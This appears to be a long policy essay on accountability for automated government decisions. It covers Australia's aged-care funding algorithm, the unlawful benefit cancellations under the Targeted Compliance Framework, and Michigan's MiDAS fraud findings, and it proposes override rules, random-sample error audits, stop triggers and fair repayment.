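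The best way to build such a formula is to assess many people, see what care they go on to need, and check whether that care helped. Hindustan Times reports no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts estimated from people's answers how much support those people would need. That is a sensible way to start when nobody has data on outcomes, but it doesn't show how often the formula gives the right level of support.

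### What the released documents show

On 31 October 2025, the day before the new Aged Care Act took effect, the department planned to phone the organisations that employ assessors. According to its talking points, assessors could still override the algorithm to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, but could no longer move someone from one ongoing level to another, for example from level 3 to level 4. The department made no exception for First Nations people, though it advised assessors to consider culturally appropriate tests.

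The department expected objections. One question in its briefing began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement", and asked how anyone would know the algorithm was right. The suggested answer was that the algorithm was based on more than 22,000 assessments, that assessors still used their judgement when filling in the questionnaire, and that the department would monitor the results.

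Those assessments came from a three-month trial that began in April 2023. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data to see whether the department could use it to build a classification system. It assumed the system would at first run alongside human funding decisions, and called such a period prudent. The review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. Taylor Fry also urged the department to validate the data further and not to rely on its opinion alone.

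The review also found that assessors had used the scales for incontinence and depression in fewer than 3% of the assessments, or at most about 660 people for each scale. This isn't necessarily a fault, because most applicants probably didn't meet the criteria for these tests. But it left the department with little evidence on some of the people who need the most help.

The department later used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to revise the algorithm, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). More assessments can improve a formula, but showing that it works safely without a human requires comparing its results with an independent judgement of what each person needs.

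Assessors could have supplied that comparison. The software still had an override button, with a prompt for a reason. But the department planned to monitor use of the button as part of managing the assessors' contracts, and to help organisations deal with overrides that broke the new guidance. The department could instead have let assessors record the level they would have chosen, without changing the result. If they had disagreed with the algorithm in 5% of ordinary cases and 40% of cases like Petrie's, the department would have known to investigate how the algorithm handled cases like his.

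### What the ombudsman and the Senate found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, investigates complaints about federal agencies. On 26 October 2026 he reported that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. In Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, he says the department set up legal rules without understanding important parts of them, and may still not understand them.

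Besides the missing override, he criticised the department for not meeting two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, the unlawful debt scheme. One called for plain explanations, published rules and a way to seek review, and the other for a body to audit automated decisions. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair* adds that the department's statements gave the impression that past trials and consultations had covered the current tool, when they had covered earlier versions. The department had also failed to enforce quality control in the assessors' contracts or check that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications.

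Anderson said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that it was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. Both can be correct, because a formula that specialists could easily check is still opaque to anyone who has not seen it. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, but EconoTimes reports that the ombudsman could not yet say whether outsiders could use that information to reproduce a result.

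The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or how often people got the wrong level. Orange City Life reports Anderson's view that many outcomes were inappropriate. Complaints can support that view for particular people. Socialmag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes one from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease, who faced a ten- to eleven-month wait despite considerable needs. But neither complaints nor appeals can give an error rate. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Senate heard the department had received 834 requests for internal review. Among the outcomes Aged Care Guide lists, reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132.

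That is a success rate of 59% among the reviews that ended in one of these two ways, but people with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review. Another 215 people withdrew, and 102 requests had no legal standing. If reviewers have to follow the same Rules, they can correct a wrong answer in Petrie's questionnaire but not a formula that undervalues her disease. The 132 changes may therefore reflect faulty interviews more than problems with the algorithm.

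A Senate committee reached similar conclusions to Anderson's in November. Its interim report made 19 recommendations, including an immediate law change to let clinicians override the algorithms during assessments, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, reports that the committee blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care. Labor senators, whose party is in government, reserved their comments for the final report, and the inquiry now runs until November 2027.

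The government has chosen a narrower remedy. From January 2027, it expects to let assessors refer a result they think is wrong to the department for review, but only in exceptional circumstances. Anderson doubted that this would be enough. He recommended that the delegate be able to substitute a decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests, but the department only "noted" this recommendation. The government has also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of 2027.

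### The department's case for consistency

The department argues that people with similar needs should get the same funding wherever they live and whoever assesses them. The argument is strong, because judges and officials differ widely when they decide similar cases without software. An override could also favour people with articulate families, who know what to ask an assessor for.

If the budget is fixed, money spent on one person can't be spent on another. Suppose assessors moved 10,000 people up one level at an average cost of A$10,000 each a year. That A$100 million could instead pay for about 9,300 people at level 1. This matters because more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June 2026. The concern was weaker in the last financial year, when the government underspent by A$1.4 billion, according to figures an MP cited in Parliament. The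 aged care minister, Sam Rae, blamed a shortage of capacity among providers.

Rae also said in August that the government had reduced waits for assessment and improved accuracy (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Minister Butler, doorstop*, 2026). The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, for an average of 53.5 days. Anderson's investigation neither confirms nor refutes the claim about accuracy.

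But a formula that gives too little weight to fast-progressing diseases will underfund every applicant like Petrie. The department could allow overrides and still keep most of the consistency by requiring written reasons, having a second clinician check a random sample, and comparing how often each assessor overrides the formula. It would first have to make sure that the assessors are qualified to use that discretion.

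### When does an output count as a decision?

A statute usually gives a power to a minister, a department head or the holder of a particular post, who may delegate it to other officials. Whoever uses the power must consider the case and often has to give reasons. If the law leaves the delegate a choice, she may not simply do what someone else tells her.

The Aged Care Act leaves the delegate very little choice about funding levels. Section 78 requires the delegate to classify people according to the Rules, and the department reads the Rules as forbidding any ongoing level other than the one the algorithm produces. On that reading, a delegate who believes Petrie needs level 5 must still approve level 3 if the algorithm produces it, even though the decision carries the delegate's name.

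An automated output may not legally be a decision at all. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a letter that appeared to settle his debt, including interest, for a payment of about A$839,000. He paid, and the tax office then asked for more interest. An official had entered details into a system that produced the letter from a template, and had not read it before it went out. The Full Federal Court held, by two to one, that the letter was not a decision to waive the interest, because a decision required a person to have reached a conclusion through a mental process, as well as some outward expression of that conclusion.

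The dissenting judge, Duncan Kerr, thought that the legal idea of a decision had to change because machines now do part or all of the deciding. The majority's rule protects an agency from being bound by a computer's mistake, but it also lets the agency disown a letter that someone has relied on. An output may also be harder to challenge in court if the law does not recognise it as a decision.

The ruling would probably not undo Petrie's funding level if a delegate knowingly approved it. Her priority category is less certain to stand if no person considered it. Parliament can remove the doubt by deeming a computer's output to be an official's decision, as Australian social security law does for the head of the department. This gives the claimant someone to appeal against, but the department head may know nothing about her case.

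American courts have approached the problem through due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment before the government takes away something a person is entitled to. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities challenged the formula that Idaho used to set their care budgets, which the state had at first refused to disclose, calling it a trade secret. In 2016 a federal judge found that the formula rested on unreliable data and that the state had not adequately explained or tested it. He held that the formula violated due process and ordered the state to fix it. The claimants didn't have to identify an official who had made a mistake in their own cases.

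In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged scores that a private company calculated from their pupils' test results. The school district used the scores in deciding whom to fire, but could not check them because the company kept its method secret. The judge refused to dismiss the teachers' due process claim because they had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were right. He accepted that the company could keep its method secret, but said the remedy for an unconstitutional policy was to overturn it. The district later settled and agreed not to fire teachers on the basis of scores the teachers could not verify.

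Neither American ruling binds an Australian court, and Australia has no equivalent constitutional guarantee. The rulings are still useful because both judges looked at the agency's whole method. A court that asked only whether the delegate had followed the Rules in Petrie's case would have found nothing wrong.

### How blame reaches the person with least control

Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the delegate's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. One of its examples is the Air France crash of 2009, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to handle a situation they did not understand. They made serious errors, but other people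 had designed the cockpit, the automation and the training.

In aged care, Petrie would probably complain to the assessor who came to her home, but the assessor controls little of the result, as the table shows.

| What shaped the result | Who controlled it | Could the assessor change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the questionnaire | Assessor | Yes |
| Criteria for each level | Government, through the Rules | No |
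| Weights of the compounding factors | Department | No |
| Limits on overrides | Government and department | No |
| Checks on assessors' qualifications | Department and the assessors' employers | No |
| Review after the decision | Department | No, but from January 2027 she should be able to refer a case |

The assessor should answer for a careless interview, but she should not have to defend weights she has never seen. The arrangement may also tempt her to exaggerate an answer so that the algorithm assigns the level she thinks is right. The client then gets the care she needs, but the false answer enters the data the department uses to revise the formula.

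An override can create a crumple zone as well. If assessors can correct every result but have only a few minutes to do it, the department can blame them for each error they miss. An auditor should therefore check whether the person who answers for a result had the information, time and authority to change it.

### What contracts can hide

Using outside companies makes it even harder to see who controls what. The Australian department awarded contracts worth A$1.5 billion over five years to the organisations that carry out aged care assessments. When it failed to enforce their quality controls, a poor interview could be the fault of the assessor, her employer or the department, and each could blame another.

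Payment terms can also affect decisions that officially belong to the government. In January 2026 Medicare, the American public health insurance mainly for people over 65, began a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments, such as nerve-stimulating implants and some knee operations. Any recommendation to refuse a request must come from a licensed clinician. Medicare pays each company a share of the spending that its reviews prevent, adjusted for its performance on quality measures.

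Medicare has a reasonable case for this design. It spends a lot on treatments that do patients no good, and a company that earned a fixed fee for each request would have no reason to look for them. The trial does not change which treatments Medicare covers, and doctors can resubmit a request.

But the company earns more when it refuses more. Suppose its share is 10% and the average treatment costs $5,000. The company then earns $500 from each refusal that isn't overturned, whether or not the patient needed the treatment. If 100 of its refusals in a year are wrong and nobody contests them, it earns $50,000 from those errors. The quality adjustment protects patients only if a wrong refusal costs the company more than $500 on average, which depends on how many wrong refusals Medicare finds.

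The clinician who signs a refusal could take the blame for failures she had little control over. She answers for the medical judgement, but she may not control the company's targets, the order in which the software presents the evidence, or her own workload. An auditor would need the contract as well as the model. The contract should say who may inspect the software, who must report a fault, and how much the company gains or loses from each kind of error. It should also let the agency examine a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. If a supplier will not accept these terms, the agency should not sign the contract, because it could not properly answer for the decisions.

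### Three answers, tested on aged care

Many lawyers would make one named official answer for each decision. Their best argument is that only a person can listen to an objection and explain why it did or didn't persuade her. Petrie's doctor, for example, could call the official and explain how fast the disease will progress. A named official also has a reason to look carefully, whereas spreading responsibility across an assessor, a supplier and a department can easily leave nobody responsible.

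Australia already has this official, the assessment delegate, but has not given her the power to act on what the doctor says. With the override that Anderson recommends, she could help Petrie at once, as long as she was qualified and had time. She would be much less useful against a fault in the formula itself. If the formula underfunded 5,000 people with similar diseases, each person would depend on a different delegate to notice the error, and studies of human reviewers suggest that many delegates would miss it.

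The alternative is to hold the institution responsible for the system. The department chose the data, the formula and the limits on overrides, and only it can correct them for everyone. As in Idaho, claimants would not have to prove that a particular official had been careless. This approach fits most of Anderson's findings, which concern testing, explanation, contracts and law.

An institution can also be criticised and change little. The department "noted" the main recommendation, and the officials who designed a system may have left by the time an ombudsman reports. Institutional responsibility works better if one senior official has to approve the system, publish its error rates and stop it if those rates are too high. Even then, Petrie would need a quicker remedy than a review that reports in 2027.

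Some critics hold that certain decisions should never be delegated to software. A formula can weigh only the circumstances its designers thought of, and people who depend on the state for basic care often have lives that don't fit the questions. When Parliament gives an official discretion, it expects her to consider the circumstances a formula leaves out. A wrong answer may also do harm that can't be undone, for instance if Petrie falls while she waits and has to leave her home. Hindustan Times reports that Lynda Henderson, who helped design the assessment tool, has spoken of her "fury" at its use as a prescriptive algorithm.

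A complete ban on software in aged care would lose the benefits of consistency and be hard to draft. If the law forbade agencies to automate discretion, a government could replace the discretion with a detailed formula in the Rules, then automate the formula. On the department's reading, that is roughly the position in aged care now. A better rule would bar the government from making a result final unless an official can depart from it for good reason.

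The aged-care case supports dividing responsibility. The department should answer for the formula and prove that it works, and a qualified delegate who has met the applicant should answer for whether the formula fits that person. The review route due in January gives the delegate's task to department officials who will not have met the applicant. Whether this is good enough depends on how quickly they respond and how narrowly they define "exceptional", both of which an auditor could measure.

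### Australia's bills on automated decisions

Two private member's bills would change the position. Senator Anne Ruston's bill, which covers only aged care, would require assessment tools to "support, not replace" professional judgement. HelloCare (2026) reports that notices would also have to explain how the tool was used. The Senate has passed the bill, but the House of Representatives had not yet approved it when iTnews reported on it.

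Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a broader bill in the House on 7 September 2026, the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill, which would cover federal agencies in general. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would have to assess risks, explain automated decisions and keep a human accountable, with stricter controls on high-risk uses. The bill would forbid automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. Kyabram Free Press' *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* adds that humans could overrule decisions made by computers.

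The right to an explanation and the power to overrule would matter most for Petrie. The ban on automating discretion might not help her, because the department could argue that the Rules leave no discretion to automate. A compulsory risk assessment could have helped earlier, if it had made the department examine the question Taylor Fry's review left out.

The government is unlikely to support Chaney's bill because the Attorney-General's Department is preparing its own framework. The department closed its public consultation in January 2025 and by early November 2026 had given no date for a draft, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026). The Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research group, called that month for compulsory audits, a public list of automated systems and an oversight body with the power to investigate them.

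By contrast, a government bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, would let computers make "evaluative determinations". iTnews reports that these would include exercising discretion. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, warned that automated decisions in the scheme would become harder to review.

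## What should happen when a system is found to have been wrong?

Whoever is responsible for a system must also notice when it fails, stop the harm, find the people affected, decide their cases again, repay them and correct the software. Australia's employment department was slow at almost every step when its penalty system for job seekers, the Targeted Compliance Framework, turned out to be cancelling benefits unlawfully. Fewer than 1,000 people were affected, yet the first letters to them went out about 21 months after the first warning.

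### How a change in the law went unnoticed

Australian job seekers have to attend appointments, apply for jobs and meet other conditions to keep their benefit. Those who repeatedly fail can lose one week's payment, then two weeks', and then have the benefit cancelled. After a cancellation they lose four weeks' money and have to apply again. Parliament changed the law from April 2022 so that an official "may", rather than "must", impose the penalty if the person has no reasonable excuse.

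Officials now had to consider whether cancelling a payment was appropriate. It might not be if, for example, someone missed a morning appointment without a good excuse but turned up that afternoon. But the software still worked the old way. It cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, so the official had no chance to decide otherwise.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (August 2025) reports that the department believed the amendment would not change any process. Its policy staff assumed that the lawyers knew how the software worked, and the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the new wording. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, had asked in April 2021 what removing "must" would mean, and said it was "critically important" to discuss it. After a meeting four days later,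 the department wrote that it understood there would be no effect on Services Australia.

Both agencies had quality checks. The department tested its software against its own business rules, but could not show that it had tested the software against the law. Services Australia's checkers looked for decisions without legal support, but the agency assumed the automatic cancellations were lawful.

A test based on the amended Act would have caught the fault before the change took effect. A lawyer and a tester could have created a test case for the job seeker who turns up in the afternoon, recorded that he had no reasonable excuse, and found that they had no way to keep his payment going. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guidance tells agencies to test from the legislation each time they modify a system. Agencies must also run the test when the law changes, because in this case the software was not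 modified to match the new law.

Counting the cases in which officials found no excuse but still decided against cancelling could have given a later warning. Officials who really have a choice will sometimes decide this way, so if none had done so in six months, a manager should have asked why.

### Why appeals miss most errors

Appeals can expose a fault, but often slowly. *An Australian’s Struggle for Support in a System Primed to Punish* (O'Donovan, 2026) describes a man whose benefit the government cancelled in July 2025, two days after granting it. A tribunal ruled on his case almost a year later.

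Appeals are a biased measure of error. Suppose an office refuses 10,000 claims a year, 2% of those people appeal, and half of them win. The office knows that 100 refusals were wrong and 100 were right, but it doesn't know how many of the other 9,800 were wrong. A manager might assume that all of those were right and report an error rate of 1% (100 in 10,000), while a critic might assume that they were wrong as often as the appealed refusals and claim 50% (100 in 200).

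The office can replace these assumptions with evidence by re-examining a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. The overall error rate is then

error rate = a × w + (1 − a) × s

where a is the share of people who appeal, w the share of appeals that succeed, and s the share of wrong refusals in the sample. The table shows three possible results from a sample of 400.

| Wrong refusals in the sample | Overall error rate | Share of all errors that appeals corrected |
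|---|---|---|
| 2 (0.5%) | 1.5% | 67% |
| 32 (8%) | 8.8% | 11% |
| 200 (50%) | 50% | 2% |

The appeal figures are the same in every row. In the middle row, the true error rate is plausibly between about 7% and 12%, and that range is still far more informative than the appeal figures alone.

Appeals are better than random samples at revealing the causes of errors. If 30 of the 100 people who won their appeals had a bankrupt employer, as Helen Marsh did, the office can search its records for everyone else with a bankrupt employer. A random sample might contain too few of these people for anyone to notice the pattern.

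### When to stop

The employment department learned of the problem in September 2023, when outside lawyers raised it while advising on something else. The department then took almost six weeks to formally request advice, received a draft in March 2024, and paused the cancellations on 4 July. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have paused them at the first warning, but concluded that by March it knew enough to act.

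The delay did a lot of harm for a small saving. The software made 985 unlawful cancellations in about 27 months, or 36 a month. If they were spread evenly, about 360 came after the warning. The department later repaid an average of about A$1,445 per person, so stopping in September would have cost the government roughly A$520,000, even if all of those people had deserved the penalty. For someone without savings, four weeks without income can mean missing the rent. This estimate leaves out any effect the penalties had in encouraging other people to comply, but the department could have kept the shorter penalties while it checked the law on cancellation.

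It is easier to stop if the agency has set the conditions in advance, as Amsterdam did before it abandoned its welfare model. Marsh's office could adopt rules like these:

| Warning | Limit fixed in advance | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Legal advice | A lawyer writes, even in a draft, that the system probably breaks the law | Stop the decisions concerned within two working days |
| Random sample | 10 or more wrong refusals in a monthly sample of 200 | Stop refusals that rely on the system the same day |
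| Successful appeals | Five in a month with the same cause | Check 50 similar cases within ten working days |
| Missing records | Five or more of the 200 sampled decisions have no usable audit trail | Stop using the system on new claims until the logging works |

The limit of ten wrong refusals is based on the office normally getting about 2% of refusals wrong. At that rate, chance alone would trigger a stop about once in 11 years. If the error rate rose to 8%, the office would have a 96% chance of stopping in the first month. At 5%, it would stop in slightly more than half of all months. An office may reasonably choose other limits, but it should choose them before it sees the results. The accountable official could keep the system running after a trigger only by publishing signed reasons, which would expire after 30 days.

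Stopping a system can also hurt people who depend on the service. Suppose Marsh's office decides 2,000 claims a month, and reading a whole file takes an hour longer than reading the summary. Without the summariser, the office would need another 2,000 hours a month, the time of about 14 officials. If it cannot find the staff, more people will wait for a first payment.

The office can avoid most of this by stopping only the harmful results. If officials read the whole file only before refusing a claim, the extra work falls to 600 hours, or the work of about four officials. Some wrong approvals will get through, but they cost the office money and don't leave a claimant without income. The office could also send claims with high fraud scores to the ordinary queue and check a random share of them after payment.

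Someone then has to make sure the pause works. After the Australian department decided to pause cancellations, its software still wrongly cancelled the payments of 45 people under another rule. In February 2025, seven months after the pause began, Services Australia was still warning a job seeker that another failure could lead to cancellation.

### Michigan's look-back review

A look-back review re-examines past decisions after an agency finds a fault in the system. Michigan carried out a large review of fraud findings made with MiDAS, a system its unemployment agency introduced in October 2013. Until August 2015, the agency let MiDAS make fraud findings and impose penalties without staff involvement. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) attributes 72% of the reversals in one group of cases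 to averaged quarterly wages, an error similar to Robodebt's.

The first strong sign came from appeals. In 2015 the agency took back 8,500 cases that were waiting for a judge. Staff confirmed fraud in only 8% of the first 7,328 they reviewed, according to FOX 17's *Thousands of unemployment cases reviewed; 8% affirmed as fraud* (2015).

The agency then reviewed more of the computer's findings, and by January 2017 it had found no fraud in 93% of the 22,427 cases reviewed, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). It initially left out about 30,000 other cases, many of which had involved staff, but added them after pressure from Sander Levin, a member of Congress.

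SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* gives the final results for people who had never appealed.

| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% |

Appeals alone would have left almost 44,000 of these findings in place. If the agency had trusted every case an investigator handled, it would have missed nearly 10,000 of them.

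Australia also began with a narrow group, the 964 people whose benefits the department identified as cancelled under one section of the law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025) notes concerns about cancellations under another section and cites a Guardian analysis that put the number of people whose benefits were illegally cancelled at more than 300,000. An agency should therefore look for the same kind of fault, such as a missing discretion, in every type of decision, not only the type in which someone first noticed it.

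A look-back should select cases by the date of the fraud finding, not the date of the claim. InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* reports that MiDAS also searched for fraud in claims up to six years older than the system itself, and selecting by claim date could miss the people who filed them.

### What people need to know in order to object

People can't challenge a system's influence on a decision if they don't know about it. Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives them a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses on the Act's list, including decisions about benefits, even if an official made the final decision. It applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to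 their health, safety or fundamental rights. Other laws can restrict the right, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

Article 86 may be of little use to Marsh. She would have to ask for the explanation, and because the right depends on the high-risk category, it wouldn't cover a summariser that is exempt from that category. The EU has also postponed the category's rules until December 2027, so people may not be able to rely on the right before then.

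The GDPR already gives people a right to an explanation of solely automated decisions, and a score can count as such a decision if someone else relies on it heavily. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The company that made the assessment later gave her information that suggested her credit was good.

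The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used, however complex the system is. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

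A letter to Marsh that followed this approach could say:

> We used software to summarise your file and to estimate the risk of a false statement. A four-month gap in your payroll records raised the estimate. Without that gap, we would not have asked for your bank statements. The official refused your claim because your surgeon wrote that you could manage light work. We enclose the summary and a list of the pages the official read. Please tell us if anything is missing or wrong. You can ask another official to decide your claim again, and we can help you do this by phone.

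The letter would let Marsh send proof of the bankruptcy and point out that the summary leaves out the physiotherapist's note, without revealing the threshold or the model's weights. The office should explain the score when it asks for bank statements, because by the time of the refusal she has already waited five months.

When an agency admits a fault, it also has to explain the old decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the Australian department's first letters didn't say when or why it had cancelled the person's benefit. The department's final letters told people they would receive compensation but not how much, so they could not judge whether the amount was right.

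### New decisions and repayment

Under an agreement that a federal judge approved in January 2017, Michigan had to stop collecting money from people accused of fraud during the MiDAS period. It could resume only after staff had reviewed the person's case, confirmed the fraud and sent a new notice, according to the Associated Press (2017). The rule was sensible because people did not have to keep paying while the agency checked its own work.

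The agency announced $20.8 million in refunds in August 2017, two years after it ended automatic fraud findings and almost four years after the first ones. The refunds did not cover harms such as the stress of a false accusation. Claimants had sued for damages in 2015, but the state did not agree to a $20 million settlement until October 2022.

In Australia, the people affected had to do more to get compensation. The department decided to compensate only those whose benefits it would not have cancelled if officials had used their discretion. By December 2025, it had recommended payment for 651 of the 964 people. The others could send more information, and anyone with further losses, such as the cost of a loan, had to make a separate claim.

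The department argued that its compensation scheme required it to assess each person's loss. The Commonwealth Ombudsman called the approach unfair because people had to find evidence, in some cases more than three years old, to correct the government's mistake. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with 16% of those using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness. An agency can't expect everyone in this group to have kept their papers.

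The ombudsman has the better argument, because nobody can reliably work out how an official would have used a discretion that was missing from the software. Paying the other 313 people the same average amount would have cost about A$450,000. The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) reports that the government has since set aside A$44 million to repair the system and related processes.

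In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions' *Unpaid carers impacted by unclear guidance to have debts cancelled* describes a review of more than 200,000 cases after official guidance on averaging earnings had failed to reflect the law. About 25,000 carers could have a debt reduced or cancelled, or get money back. They don't need to apply, because in most cases the department already has the information. Although this fault was in guidance rather than software, the same approach would work for a benefit that a computer had wrongly stopped. The agency could repay the missing benefit automatically and invite claims only for other losses.

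### Before the system starts again

A repair can introduce new faults. In February 2024 the Australian department found that its fixes for two earlier software errors had caused a third, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people. The consultancy Deloitte reviewed the system and concluded in June 2025 that it could not give assurance about the system's decisions. Tests after a repair therefore have to cover every step that leads to a penalty, including steps that nobody meant to change.

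In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan, the head of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, made the first restart conditional on system testing, better guidance for officials and extra safeguards. The department's *Assuring integrity Targeted Compliance Framework* reports that two parts of the system resumed on 26 October 2026. One lets the department cancel benefits when people don't reconnect with their employment service within four weeks. The department expects to resume the rest, including the penalties that involve the 2022 discretion, in early 2027 with more human involvement.

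In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) objected that the department had left important questions unanswered. The group says the department cancelled more than 80,000 payments in one year under the rules now back in force. At that volume, a 1% error rate would mean more than 800 wrongful cancellations a year.

Duggan's conditions are sensible, but his statement sets no maximum error rate. The department could publish one and have an independent team check the first 300 proposed cancellations before any of them takes effect. At the earlier volume, 300 cancellations is about one working day's worth.
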